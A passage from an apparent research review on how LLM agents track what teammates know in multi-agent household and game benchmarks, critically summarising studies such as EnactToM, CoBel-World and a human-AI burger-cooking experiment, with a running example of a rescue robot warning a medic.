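In one task, three agents have to put a picture frame on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent 0 knows that the right cabinet is cabinet 43 but can't enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows that the frame is on a stool in the closet but can't enter the closet. Agent 2 can enter both rooms but has no private information about the frame or the cabinet.

If p is "the frame belongs on cabinet 43", then K_0(p) holds at the start, while K_1(p) and K_2(p) don't. Agent 0 only has to realise this and send one message. The run went as follows:

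- **Turns 1–4.** Agent 0 looks for objects and moves between rooms without sending anything.
- **Turn 5.** Agent 1 tells agent 2 to fetch the frame and put it on cabinet 40, which is a guess.
- **Turns 6–10.** Agent 2 does so. Meanwhile, agent 0 opens a chest of drawers for another part of the job.
- **Turns 12–13.** Agent 2 reports that the frame is in place, and agent 1 replies that all the goals are complete.
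- **Turn 16.** Agent 0 asks agent 2 to move the frame to cabinet 43, but the run is about to end.

Agent 1 stated a guess as an instruction, and agent 0 did its own chores first. Nobody lied or misheard. Idris would make the same mistake as agent 0 if he finished logging the drone's pictures before calling Mara.

The task is in the deepest category, with three nested K's, but agent 0 failed at the much simpler step of noticing that its teammates lacked a fact it had. Juneja and colleagues found low completion rates at every depth, so nesting can't be the main source of difficulty.

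### The scores

Each model attempted each task three times. The average is the share of all runs that succeeded. Pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k runs, and Pass^k is the share solved in all k. If a model solves task i with probability p_i and the runs are independent, the expected values are the averages over all tasks of

Pass@k: 1 − (1 − p_i)^k  Pass^k: p_i^k

Juneja and colleagues emphasise Pass^3 because a team that succeeds once in three attempts may have been lucky.

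| Model | Standard: average | Standard: Pass^3 | Standard: belief questions | Hard: average | Hard: Pass^3 | Hard: belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 5.0% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 0% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 0% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 0% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 31.7% |
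| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 0% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 0% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0% | 36.7% |

Some runs of the last three models never took place because of technical problems, and Juneja and colleagues counted these as failures.

Gemini-Flash could do some of the standard tasks dependably and others hardly at all. If every task had been equally difficult for it, its average of 42.5% would have given a Pass^3 of about 8% and a Pass@3 of about 81%. The actual figures were 22.5% and 70%.

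On the hard tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, yet the models averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. Juneja and colleagues interpret this as a sharp gap between reporting what a teammate knows and acting on it.

### How the teams failed

Juneja and colleagues read the records of 40 failed runs and classified 37 as breakdowns in handling who knew what. They describe five types.

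| Type of failure | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a fact that a teammate needs | 7 | Agent 0 keeps the cabinet number to itself until turn 16 |
| Doing something without making sure that the right teammate knows | 8 | An agent opens a fridge on turn 3, and its later message describes a bowl and a plate but not the fridge |
| Mishandling a private goal | Not given | The shared goal is an open fridge, but one agent has a private goal to close it, announces this and does it |
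| Wasting scarce messages | 4 | An agent that can reach only agent 1 tries agent 0, then tells agent 1 about a chest instead of the table that matters, then tries agent 0 again |
| Ignoring a teammate's limits | Not given | An agent twice asks a teammate to put a bowl in a kitchen that the teammate can't enter |

The system notified the sender after the first attempt that agent 0 was out of reach, but the sender tried again and never passed the important fact to the one teammate who could receive it. A robot would fail in the same way if it kept radioing Mara through two concrete walls when it could drive down the corridor.

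Some of the other examples are weaker evidence. The unreported fridge can't be why that run failed, because only physical conditions count toward success and the fridge was open. A more likely cause is that the agents were still looking for a bottle near the end. The request about the kitchen may have been reasonable the first time, because the agent may not have known about its teammate's limits. Juneja and colleagues say that the agent could have consulted that information, but elsewhere they list closed rooms among the facts that each agent receives privately.

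The failures over private goals are weak evidence about rescue teams. An agent that closes the fridge is following one of its instructions. Juneja and colleagues also count it as a failure when agents reveal conflicting private goals in their first messages, because teammates could then block them, but in a rescue, people would want a robot to say at once if its orders conflicted with everyone else's.

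Another of their results supports the main diagnosis more directly. When they stopped rejecting private notes that contained instructions, such as asking a teammate to open the fridge and pass on the result, the average completion rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. Teams did better when someone else had worked out who needed to tell whom. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the size of the improvement is approximate.

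### What the zero means

The zeros on the hard tasks appear to come from only 40 tasks, although each split has 150. Every overall Pass@3 and Pass^3 score is a multiple of 2.5%, or one task in 40. The margins of error also fit 40 tasks with three runs each, and the separate figures for tasks with and without private goals fit 18 and 22 tasks. Juneja and colleagues say they compared "matched" subsets but don't say how large the subsets were or how they chose them. With 40 tasks, a model that could reliably complete 7% of such tasks would still score zero about one time in twenty.

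Assuming there were 40 hard tasks, the seven models succeeded in 44 of 840 runs on them. A model succeeded at the same task a second time in only two cases. That is about what we'd expect if every run had the same small chance of success, so these do look like lucky runs. The zero for Pass^3 therefore adds little to the averages. At an average success rate of 5%, a model would succeed three times in a row on a given task in about one of every 8,000 sets of three runs.

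The averages are low partly by design. Juneja and colleagues wanted tasks that stay difficult as models improve, so they showed the task-writing model examples that GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-v3.2 and a Claude Sonnet model had attempted. These models had failed 80% of the examples used for the standard split and 90% of those used for the hard split. According to an appendix, the pipeline also normally accepts a task only if the target model fails it with private information and succeeds with full information. A low score for GPT-5.4 on these tasks therefore isn't an estimate of how often it would fail in an ordinary house.

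Selection doesn't explain everything, since neither Gemini model was among the three and both did far worse on the hard tasks than on the standard ones. But the gap between acting and answering is hard to interpret, because the pipeline selected for tasks that teams failed to complete and not for wrong answers to the belief questions. All seven models did better on those questions in the hard split than in the standard one, DeepSeek-v3.2 by nearly 37 points. On the standard tasks, the seven models' average scores were nearly equal, at 18.7% for completing the task and 19.1% for the belief questions. Both Gemini models completed tasks more often than they passed the belief questions.

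The two scores can also concern different facts. In the picture-frame task, success depended on who knew the cabinet number, while the belief questions come from the K conditions in the goal. And because the questions come after the run, a model can answer from the complete record of what it saw and heard. Agent 0 might correctly say at the end that agent 2 had lacked the cabinet number, even if it hadn't considered this on turn 1. Asking an agent about the fact its next action depends on, just before it acts, would make the comparison fairer.

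Juneja and colleagues don't say whether one model controlled every agent in a task, but it probably did, because they list one model per row. If so, each score belongs to a team, and one agent's mistake can make the whole team fail. Three agents that each did their part correctly 75% of the time, independently of one another, would succeed together about 42% of the time, which is roughly Gemini-Flash's average on the standard tasks. A single robot working with competent people might do better than these scores suggest, or worse if people are less predictable than copies of its own model.

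The full-information check has a similar limitation. It shows that the model used for checking could do the physical work, but the paper gives no full-information scores for the seven models in the table, so the weaker ones may have failed because they couldn't find the bottle. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that future work should separate these skills better for weaker models. They also didn't test people on the tasks, so we don't know how often a human team with the same few messages and about 19 turns would succeed.

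The results date from May 2026 and don't cover Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which Yin and colleagues tested as observers that October. The table lists the Gemini models without version numbers, so it isn't clear whether Gemini-Pro is the Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview that tracked beliefs almost perfectly in Yin and colleagues' household histories. If it is, then a model can track beliefs well as an observer and still perform poorly as a teammate.

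### Other ways to test the same ability

Task completion is a crude measure of functional theory of mind because agents can fail for many other reasons. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) instead measures belief-sensitive messaging, which is whether agents adapt what they say to what their partner currently knows. By this measure, agent 0's silence on turns 1 to 4 would count as a mistake even if agent 1 had guessed the right cabinet.

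Agents may coordinate just by reacting to what they see a partner do, so success, like failure, can be misleading evidence of whether they reason about what the partner thinks. According to *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, frequent mentions of a partner aren't necessarily evidence of such reasoning either. Riemer and colleagues are less concerned about this, since they define functional theory of mind by how well an agent adapts and say that the agent needs no explicit model of its partner. A rescue robot can do without such a model only while it can see its partner. If it adapts to Mara by watching which way she walks, it can't adapt while she is behind a wall, and by the time she comes into view she may already be on her way to the stair.

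*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) is based on a board game. A player gives clues that a teammate should be able to decode but an opponent who hears them should not, so giving a good clue means acting on an estimate of what each listener knows. Players don't have to search a house or carry objects, and the researchers tried to make everything else about the game as easy as possible. A poor score is therefore less likely than in EnactToM to come from trouble with other parts of the task.

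Unlike Juneja and colleagues, Lupu and colleagues also compared models with people. On key measures of play, the models did worse than people and worse than simple programs that compare words by how similarly people use them. The researchers then built versions of two classic psychology experiments into the game and found that the models had weaknesses like those of children under five. A word game resembles a rescue less than tasks in a house do, but the result makes it harder to blame EnactToM's low scores entirely on navigation or on the choice of tasks.

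Surprisingly, Lupu and colleagues reported in June 2025 that the latest reasoning models did significantly worse on the psychology experiments than older models. Riemer and colleagues saw something similar when DeepSeek-R1 played well but predicted its partner badly, and they wonder whether training a model to reason reduces its ability to predict others. Lupu and colleagues' finding may not apply to current models, but it still gives a rescue team reason to repeat its tests whenever a developer replaces the model in its robots, even if the new one scores higher on everything else.

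## Which additions to a language model make its tracking more reliable?

A language model can correctly state what a teammate knows and then fail to use that information when it plans. Researchers have tried to fix this by adding components around the model. One is a belief record, an updated list of what the robot thinks each team member knows, kept outside the model's running text. Others adjust how deeply the model reasons about a partner, or make it predict the partner's next action before choosing its own.

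### A belief record for Mara's team

Each entry in a belief record should give both a belief and the evidence for it. In *MASBench* (2026), for example, a test in which agents look for resources and warehouses on a map, each entry in an agent's memory has a time, a source and a note of how stale it is. A program turns delivered messages into further entries. A rescue robot's entries also need to name the person whose belief they describe.

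The robot could update such a record in four steps:

1. When something happens, work out who could have seen it or received a message about it.
2. Revise the entries of those people only.
3. Store the time and the evidence with each revised entry.
4. Before acting or speaking, look up the entries of everyone whom the action affects.

The table applies these steps to the east stair.

| Event | Evidence | What Mara believes | What Idris believes | What Idris thinks Mara knows |
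|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 Mara climbs the stair | The robot's camera | The stair is standing | The stair is standing | No entry |
| 14:20 The stair collapses | The drone's camera | No change | No change | No entry |
| 14:21 The drone warns the whole team | A receipt from Idris's tablet, none from Mara's radio | Warning sent but not acknowledged; assume she still trusts the stair | Probably knows it is down | Probably thinks she knows |
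| 14:24 The robot drives over and tells Mara | Her reply, "copy, east stair is out" | Knows it is down | No change | No change, but he is now right |

Mara's entry at 14:21 needs to record uncertainty rather than a plain yes or no, because the missing receipt doesn't settle whether the warning arrived. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticises existing memory systems for losing this uncertainty by storing conclusions drawn from partial evidence as settled facts.

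The robot could store a probability instead. Suppose that half of all messages get through the concrete, and that Mara's radio returns a receipt for 80% of those that do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the warning arrived, given that no receipt came back, is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

These figures are invented, but with anything like them the robot should go and tell her.

### Collaborative belief reasoning

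Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, built a belief record into a system called CoBel-World. (This is not the group that ran the menu-planning tests.) Each agent writes its beliefs in a fixed format. "Alice BELIEVE Bob HOLD banana" records Alice's belief about the world, while "Alice BELIEVE Bob BELIEVE apple IN bedroom" records her belief about what Bob believes. The paper counts from zero, so it calls the second kind first-order, while earlier sections of this report called it second-order.

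The system works as follows:

1. **Agreeing on a format.** Before the task, one agent proposes the types of statement that the record may contain. The other reviews them and asks for changes.
2. **Updating.** The model revises the agent's own beliefs using what it sees and the messages it receives. A separate prompt asks what the partner can learn from the dialogue, and the model adds the answer to the record.
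3. **Predicting.** The model estimates where the missing objects are and chooses a plan. It also writes down the three plans that the partner is most likely to follow.
4. **Deciding whether to speak.** The model compares the two agents' beliefs and plans. If it finds a serious conflict, such as both agents heading for the same room, it sends the facts that the partner lacks along with its own plan. Otherwise it acts without sending anything.

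The step that updates the partner's beliefs uses only the dialogue, so it doesn't record that Bob saw an apple even if Alice watches him look straight at it. Kolb and Feigh's filter covers what people see but not what they hear, and a rescue robot would need to track both.

CoBel-World also has no step for acknowledgements. At 14:21 the drone's warning is part of the dialogue, so the system would probably record that Mara knows about the stair, which is false attribution of knowledge. Wang and colleagues' tests would not reveal this mistake because the agents in them receive one another's messages. Wang and colleagues call the updates "Bayesian-style", but the record contains statements without probabilities, so it could not store the one-in-six chance that the warning arrived.

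### What the record gained and what it cost

Wang and colleagues tested CoBel-World on two sets of simulated household tasks, with three trials per configuration. In the first set, two agents have a fixed time to find ten objects and carry them to a bed. They compared CoBel-World with two other systems that use language models. CoELA uses a template to write messages at fixed points, and CaPo starts a multi-round discussion whenever certain events occur. The table gives the share of objects delivered and the average number of tokens (pieces of words) in the messages sent during a task.

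| Model | Delivered: CoELA | Delivered: CaPo | Delivered: CoBel-World | Tokens: CoELA | Tokens: CaPo | Tokens: CoBel-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.2% | 64.6% | 84.6% | 3,735 | 7,711 | 1,475 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.9% | 57.1% | 79.7% | 3,000 | 7,052 | 641 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7% | 79.4% | 85.1% | 2,512 | 4,433 | 901 |

CoBel-World delivered more with every model and used 61 to 79% fewer message tokens than CoELA. The 17-point gain with DeepSeek is partly due to a weak baseline, since two rule-based planners with no language model delivered 75.8%.

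The second set has chores such as laying a table or loading a dishwasher. When agents received a list of everything in the room, GPT-4o needed 52.3 steps with CoBel-World and 59.9 with the better of the other two systems. With only a camera view, it needed 71.3 and 98.7 steps, respectively. Qwen3-32B improved much less on simple methods. With the camera view, it needed 99.3 steps, compared with 101.6 for a pair of planners without a language model.

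The token counts cover only the messages. CoBel-World uses eight different prompts for updating, predicting, planning and deciding what to send, and Wang and colleagues don't report how many tokens these use. The system saves radio time by doing more computation. That may be worthwhile in Mara's building, where the radio is unreliable, as long as the extra computation doesn't delay the robot's warning to her too long.

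Mara will not keep a record in this format, so it matters whether the method helps when only one teammate uses it. A CoBel-World agent working with a CoELA agent delivered 73% of the objects, compared with 63% for two CoELA agents and 80% for two CoBel-World agents. But the CoELA partner was a program that writes its messages from a template, and those are easier to follow than a medic's messages over a bad radio link.

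### Better inference or better memory?

A record could improve a team's results just by restating the model's earlier observations, without improving its reasoning about teammates. For example, Li and colleagues' written belief state made GPT-4's teams much faster, although it had no entries for what teammates knew.

An ablation, which removes one part of a system and repeats the test, can help separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues ran one with GPT-4o on the chores, where the full system took 52 steps. Writing beliefs as ordinary text instead of fixed statements raised this to 55, a small difference given that the system's results varied by about 1.6 steps between trials. Removing the part that updates beliefs and makes predictions raised the count to 68.

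The gain in the second result may not come from reasoning about partners. The removed part estimates the partner's beliefs, but it also handles the agent's own beliefs and decides when to send a message, so removing it all at once can't show which function produced the gain.

A more informative ablation would compare four versions of the same system, each with the same model and the same limit on tokens:

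| Version | What an improvement over the previous version would show |
|---|---|
| No record | (starting point) |
| A record of the robot's own observations | Better memory of the world helps |
| The same, plus a log of who saw and received what | Better memory of who had access to what helps |
| The same, plus conclusions about what each person believes | Better inference about beliefs helps |

Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the third version would help some models considerably, just as a list of who had received what helped Claude Opus 5.5. A tester could also keep every entry but swap the owners, so that Mara's entries appear under Idris's name. If the robot does just as well, it is using the record only as a reminder of the facts.

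The wording of the test questions can also separate memory from inference. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) asks what a person believes after an update, which a model must infer, and what they believed before it, which the model must retrieve after new information has arrived. A record that keeps old entries instead of overwriting them would make the earlier belief easy to retrieve. A robot would need those entries to explain, for example, why Mara set off towards the east stair at 14:22.

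Even if a record contains conclusions about beliefs, those conclusions may be poor. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) argues that beliefs obtained by prompting alone are not tied to what the person then does, so they depend heavily on the model's prior assumptions. The method in that paper trains its belief estimates to explain people's observations and actions together. CoBel-World relies on prompting, and in one of its logs the model used a prior assumption, expecting Alice to go to the kitchen because food is usually there. Wang and colleagues count this as an error because the task had not provided that information. However, they also write that objects in the rooms are placed where they plausibly would be in real life, so the guess may have been sensible.

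### Matching a partner's depth of reasoning

Suppose the ground robot and Mara meet in a narrow corridor. Each expects the other to keep going straight, so each moves aside, and they block each other again. This happens because they reason about each other to the same depth.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied this problem. Their orders describe how an agent predicts its partner's next action, and they differ from the orders of belief used for Mara and Idris:

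- An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the surroundings and doesn't predict what it will do.
- An order-1 agent assumes that its partner is order 0, predicts its action and chooses the best response.
- An order-2 agent assumes that its partner is order 1 and does the same.

Two agents fit together when their orders differ by one, because then one of them is right about how the other thinks. Mu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive agent that estimates its partner's order while they work. At each step it does the following:

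1. It imagines three versions of the partner, one for each order, and asks the model what each would do.
2. It picks one of the three predictions, favouring the version that has been right most often.
3. It chooses the action that goes best with that prediction.
4. It sees what the partner actually did and marks down the versions that were wrong.

They tried two rules for the second step. Follow-the-Leader always uses the version with the fewest errors so far. Hedge gives each version k a weight w_k, starting at 1, and picks among them at random in proportion to their weights. A wrong prediction changes the weight to

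w_k × e^(−1) ≈ 0.37 w_k

If only the order-0 version predicts the partner's first move correctly, its chance of being picked next rises from 33% to 1/(1 + 0.37 + 0.37), or about 58%. After a second such move, the chance rises to about 79%.

All the agents used Llama-3.3-70B and couldn't send messages. Each configuration ran 30 times. In each of the choice game's 15 rounds, two agents pick A or B at the same time and earn 5 points if their choices differ. In the grid task, one agent has to step out of the other's way before both can reach their targets. In the third task, the agents cook and deliver soup in a small kitchen.

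| Pair | Choice game: points out of 75 | Grid: steps (limit 30) | Soup: steps (limit 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 and order 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Order 1 and order 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| Order 0 and order 1 | 75 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| Order 1 and order 2 | 75 | 7.1 | 48.9 |
| Two adaptive agents, Follow-the-Leader | 0 | 27.2 | 51.2 |
| Two adaptive agents, Hedge | 68.2 | 8.6 | 50.5 |

In the choice game, every run starts with both agents on the same option. Two order-1 agents each expect the other to switch, so neither does, and they score nothing for 15 rounds. An adaptive agent using Follow-the-Leader scored 70 to 75 points with any partner of fixed order, but two of these agents paired together scored zero, probably because they adjusted to each other at the same time. Hedge's random picks let one of the two agents break the pattern.

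The differences are very large, but the thirty runs were close to being repeats of one run, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The model ran at a temperature of 0.1 with a fixed random seed, and in many configurations all the runs gave the same score. The adaptive agent also did no better than existing methods in a further test with varied partners in the kitchen. It averaged 48.1 or 49.2 steps, depending on the rule, while an agent trained by trial and error without a language model averaged 49.1.

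Matching matters less when there is more than one good response. Mu and colleagues added a third option to the choice game and raised the temperature to 0.9. Two order-0 agents now scored 40.5 points, and one well-matched pair, order 1 with order 2, fell to 46.5, below most of the mismatched pairs. Because the researchers changed both settings at once, we can't tell how much each contributed.

The paper gives no token counts. To predict an order-2 partner, the adaptive agent must first predict what that partner expects, so it may need as many as seven model calls before each move, compared with one for an order-0 agent. More importantly for Mara's team, both agents can see the whole scene in these tasks. The method estimates how a partner reasons from facts that everyone has, so it cannot represent that Mara is missing a fact.

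### Observing a partner, sharing facts or predicting

A robot can learn about a teammate by watching them, by exchanging facts with them or by predicting what they will do. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* tests these three sources separately. A robot and a simulated human, each controlled by its own copy of a language model, do household jobs such as moving plates to the kitchen. They know the layout of the house but have to find the objects, and they can't send each other messages. The researchers switched three additions on and off in every combination:

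- **Observing.** While the two are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Walking in hallway_1", and sees what the other currently sees.
- **Sharing.** While they are in the same room, a program gives each of them everything that the other knows about the objects.
- **Predicting.** Each agent has to state its partner's next action before choosing its own.

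Four models attempted the same 1,000 tasks once in each of the eight combinations. The table shows the weakest and strongest models. A step is one tick of the simulator, so fewer steps mean a faster team.

| Additions | Llama-3.1-8B: tasks completed | Llama-3.1-8B: steps | DeepSeek V3.2: tasks completed | DeepSeek V3.2: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 4,214 | 82.3% | 3,857 |
| Observing | 58.8% | 4,022 | 83.6% | 3,112 |
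| Sharing | 54.3% | 4,914 | 82.2% | 2,951 |
| Observing and sharing | 62.3% | 3,781 | 82.4% | 2,794 |
| Predicting | 55.0% | 4,243 | 75.2% | 5,486 |
| All three | 57.2% | 3,890 | 80.0% | 3,551 |

Observing mainly reduced wasted work. The share of DeepSeek's actions that moved things unnecessarily fell from 38.2% to 28.1%. Sharing mainly saved time, because agents no longer searched for objects their partner had already found.

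Prediction lowered the completion rate in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. Such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be noise, though a two-point gap in a single run could be. Tasks also took 9 to 60% longer, partly because of extra logging. Agents duplicated less work in most of these comparisons, so they weren't getting in each other's way more often. The researchers suspect that an agent predicts its partner will do a job, treats the job as done and leaves it, which is similar to why Idris stays off the radio.

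The experiment may make prediction look worse than it is. The models could write at most 250 tokens per decision, and switching prediction on lengthened their prompts and required them to fit reasoning about both agents within that limit. But the predictions themselves were poor. Even when the two Llama models could see the whole house, they predicted the wrong type of action for their partner's next move more than half the time.

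Sharing facts made Llama-3.1-8B perform worse unless it could also observe its partner. The shared facts didn't include a sender, so an agent that learned a cup had moved couldn't tell whether it had seen the move itself or heard about it from its partner. The researchers think the small model couldn't connect such changes with what its partner was doing, and they recommend labelling each shared fact with its source. They didn't test this explanation, but the label would be easy to add, and Mara's record has to include it anyway to show who told whom.

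In a control run with the two Llama models, both agents had complete knowledge of every object from the start. Tasks took 43% fewer steps, but 86 to 94% of the wasted work remained. Most of that waste therefore came from poor coordination rather than missing facts about objects, which limits how much a record of the world alone could help.

### When extra reasoning about beliefs does not help

*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tests two additions that resemble parts of a belief record. In the test, three agents supply a city with food, medicine and security. Each district starts with a health of 100 and uses 10 units of each resource per turn, and its health falls when stocks run low. Each agent takes seven turns and posts its plans to a memory that all three can read.

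With the first addition, each agent writes down what it expects the others to do. With the second, each agent writes down its own beliefs about the game. A language model translates these beliefs into formal statements, and a logic program checks them for contradictions with each other or with the rules. If the program finds one, it isolates the statements responsible, the language model explains the problem in ordinary words, and the agent can revise its beliefs. The agent gets up to three attempts.

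The researchers ran five models with neither addition, with each alone and with both:

- GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in every configuration, so it had little to gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well.
- GPT-3.5 improved with the additions but still had the lowest scores overall.
- Llama 3.1 8B did best when it wrote only its expectations about the others. Adding the checked beliefs made it worse.
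- GPT-4o-mini fell in between, and its results went up and down from one configuration to another.

Weaker models often predicted their teammates wrongly and then coordinated based on those predictions. Kostka and Chudziak attribute the declines to "cognitive load", meaning that small models have too much to handle at once, but they did not measure it separately.

These results can only suggest which additions to test further. The paper doesn't say how many trials each configuration had, shows the scores only in a chart and includes no significance tests. It gives no figures for tokens or computing time, though it says the resources needed for the logic checks are a constraint. All five models are old, and a current one might be like GPT-4o, which neither needed the additions nor performed worse with them.

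The logic check is also limited for a rescue team because it can't detect a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the record. It can reject a record in which Mara is on two floors at once, but not the false statement "Mara knows that the east stair is down".

### What a record cannot repair

A record preserves any errors that go into it. If the drone mistakes the west stair for the east one, the robot will still track who has heard the warning, even though it names the wrong stair. CoBel-World receives text descriptions of the camera images, so it would record a mistaken description in the same way as a correct one.

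The model can also misread a correct message. In one of Wang and colleagues' failure logs, Alice tells Bob that she will go on exploring the office and take objects to the bed. The model then records that Bob believes Alice believes the bed is in the office. Every later step can treat that entry as fact, whereas without a record the mistake might have affected only one decision. The robot should therefore store the original message beside the entry and check the two against each other.

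Some events never reach the robot's record. A firefighter may tell Mara about the stair in person, or she may work it out from the crash. The robot then gives her a warning she doesn't need, which is usually the less harmful error. It is more dangerous if she acknowledges the warning at 14:24 and has forgotten it by 14:50, because nothing happens that would make the robot revise its entry on what she knows. If the entry were timestamped, the robot could at least remind her when she picks up the casualty and turns east.

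Finally, the model may fail to use the record. In another log, Alice's reasoning correctly states that she last saw Bob in the office, but she then goes to search the office although Bob is already there. More detailed entries would not have prevented this, because the model already had the fact it needed.

An engineer could take the most important decisions away from the model by adding a short program that checks the record after every update. Whatever the model has planned, the program would send a warning whenever a known hazard lies on someone's route and that person hasn't acknowledged it. Neither CoBel-World nor Kostka and Chudziak's system has such a rule. The rule would cover only the hazards the engineer thought of, and it would still depend on the robot knowing where Mara is and which way she means to leave.

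## What changes when the teammate is a real person?

Researchers tested nearly all of the additions in the previous section on teams made entirely of software. Agents in these teams usually receive every message word for word, and copies of one model tend to interpret messages the same way. A robot working with Mara can't count on either. She may mishear a warning or forget it. She may know that the east stair is down and still turn towards it out of habit, which would mislead a robot that judges her beliefs from her movements. When she radios "bringing him down now", she doesn't say which stair, because it's obvious to her. Even in a small simulated kitchen, the players Kolb and Feigh questioned were wrong about the scene a fifth to two-fifths of the time.

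Mara also forms her own view of what the robot knows. If it passes her three times without mentioning the stair, she may take its silence to mean her way out is clear.

### Burgers against the clock

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a person and an agent reason about each other while working together. They built an online game in which the two make burgers in a ring-shaped kitchen with narrow aisles. Orders expire, each missed order deducts 10 points, and beef left too long in the pan catches fire.

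GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, was too slow to control the agent's every move, so hand-written rules did that. Every 25 time steps, the model could override the rules with a more urgent task. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) describes a similar combination of quick rules and slower reasoning, which its developers also tried with people.

In half of the games, the agent also had a theory-of-mind module. Every 75 steps, the model read the history of the game and wrote up to 100 words describing the person's habits, such as a preference for the order with the least time left, and how the agent should adapt. This differs from tracking what someone knows, because both players could see the whole kitchen.

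Zhang and colleagues recruited 80 people through a university and kept the data from 68, aged 18 to 34. Each person played three games with each version of the agent, knowing only that there were two versions. The researchers also split the participants into four groups by who could send messages. People clicked one of 11 ready-made messages, such as a request for bread, while the agent wrote its own in fewer than ten words.

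| Who could send messages | People | Best score without module | Best score with module | "I feel agent understands me", without (out of 5) | The same, with module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.8 | 165.0 | 3.75 | 3.94 |
| Person only | 17 | 175.6 | 168.5 | 4.00 | 3.59 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.5 | 169.7 | 3.47 | 3.59 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.2 | 180.8 | 3.44 | 3.83 |

The module made no significant difference to the scores. Across all 68 people, the best scores averaged 171.3 with it and 171.5 without it.

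The same module had seemed to help when the agent's partner was a program. The agent averaged 136 points over ten games with the module and 115.5 over ten games without it. Zhang and colleagues call this conclusive, but scores varied so much between games that a gap that large would appear about one time in eight even if the module had no effect. So we can't tell whether the module stopped helping when the partners were human or had never helped at all.

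The researchers compared each person's best game out of three, to reduce the influence of bad games played while people were still learning. But the best game is the wrong one to look at for a rescue, because a best-of-three score, like Pass@3, can't show whether the module prevented the worst outcomes.

### What talking cost

Teams that couldn't exchange messages scored about 179 points, and teams with two-way messaging scored about 164, a gap equal to the value of one lettuce burger. The two-way teams also had 0.77 more failures per game, such as missed orders and pan fires, than teams in which only the person could send messages.

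Participants said that sending messages added to their workload and hurt their play, probably because they had to take a hand off the controls to click a button. But most sent fewer than one message per game, so sending can't explain much of the gap. Reading messages may have hurt their play more, since most people who received them from the agent said it was hard to pay attention to them. Each group also had different people in it, and only 16 to 18 of them, so some of the gap could come from differences in skill.

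Some messages did help. People who read them avoided jobs that the agent had said it was already doing, although a few noticed that the agent's actions didn't match its messages.

The results suggest that under time pressure a robot should keep its warning short and let Mara answer without using her hands, not that it should keep quiet. Players in this kitchen could learn most of what a message would tell them by glancing at the screen, apart from which burger their partner was making, but Mara can't see the stair from where she is kneeling.

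### Feeling understood

After each game, participants rated how far they agreed that the agent understood them. Zhang and colleagues report that the module raised these ratings in every group, by about a third of a standard deviation overall. But in their table, the rating fell from 4.00 to 3.59 in the group where only people could send messages. If those two figures were printed in the wrong order, the table roughly matches the reported effect. As printed, the average rise is less than 0.1 points.

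Even a real rise would be weak evidence that the agent's inferences were correct. Most participants noticed a difference between the two agents but couldn't accurately tell which one understood people better. They tended to feel understood when the agent's actions complemented theirs, which an agent can achieve just by reacting to what it sees. Zhang and colleagues didn't report how often the module's notes about a person were right.

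In Mara's case, feeling understood could even be a bad sign. If the robot sees her preparing to leave and carries her equipment to the east stair, she will probably feel that it understands her, because it has fitted in with her plan. A robot that blocks her way and corrects her may annoy her much more, even though it has made the important inference, that she is mistaken.

A robot could instead show people what it believes about them, so they can correct it. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested this with 279 people. Each person walked a character to one of four stations, and a software "fetcher", which didn't use a language model, had to work out which one and bring the right tool. Whenever the person stepped away from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled the rest. It committed to a station once that station's probability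 passed 0.95.

One group always saw which stations the fetcher still considered possible, a second could press a button to see them, and a third never saw them. The groups took similar numbers of steps (p = 0.965) and gave similar satisfaction ratings (p = 0.11). In their written comments, people who always saw the fetcher's beliefs more often described trying to steer it, while 36% of those who never saw them said its behaviour confused them. Amitai and colleagues conclude that sharing beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration, but they base this only on the comments, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked. Amitai and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which an agent that shared its own intentions gained people's trust without a matching improvement in performance.

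People in this game could watch the fetcher move, though some found its movements confusing. A display could be more useful to Idris, who has no other way to notice that the robot wrongly thinks Mara has received the warning.

### Building from opposite sides

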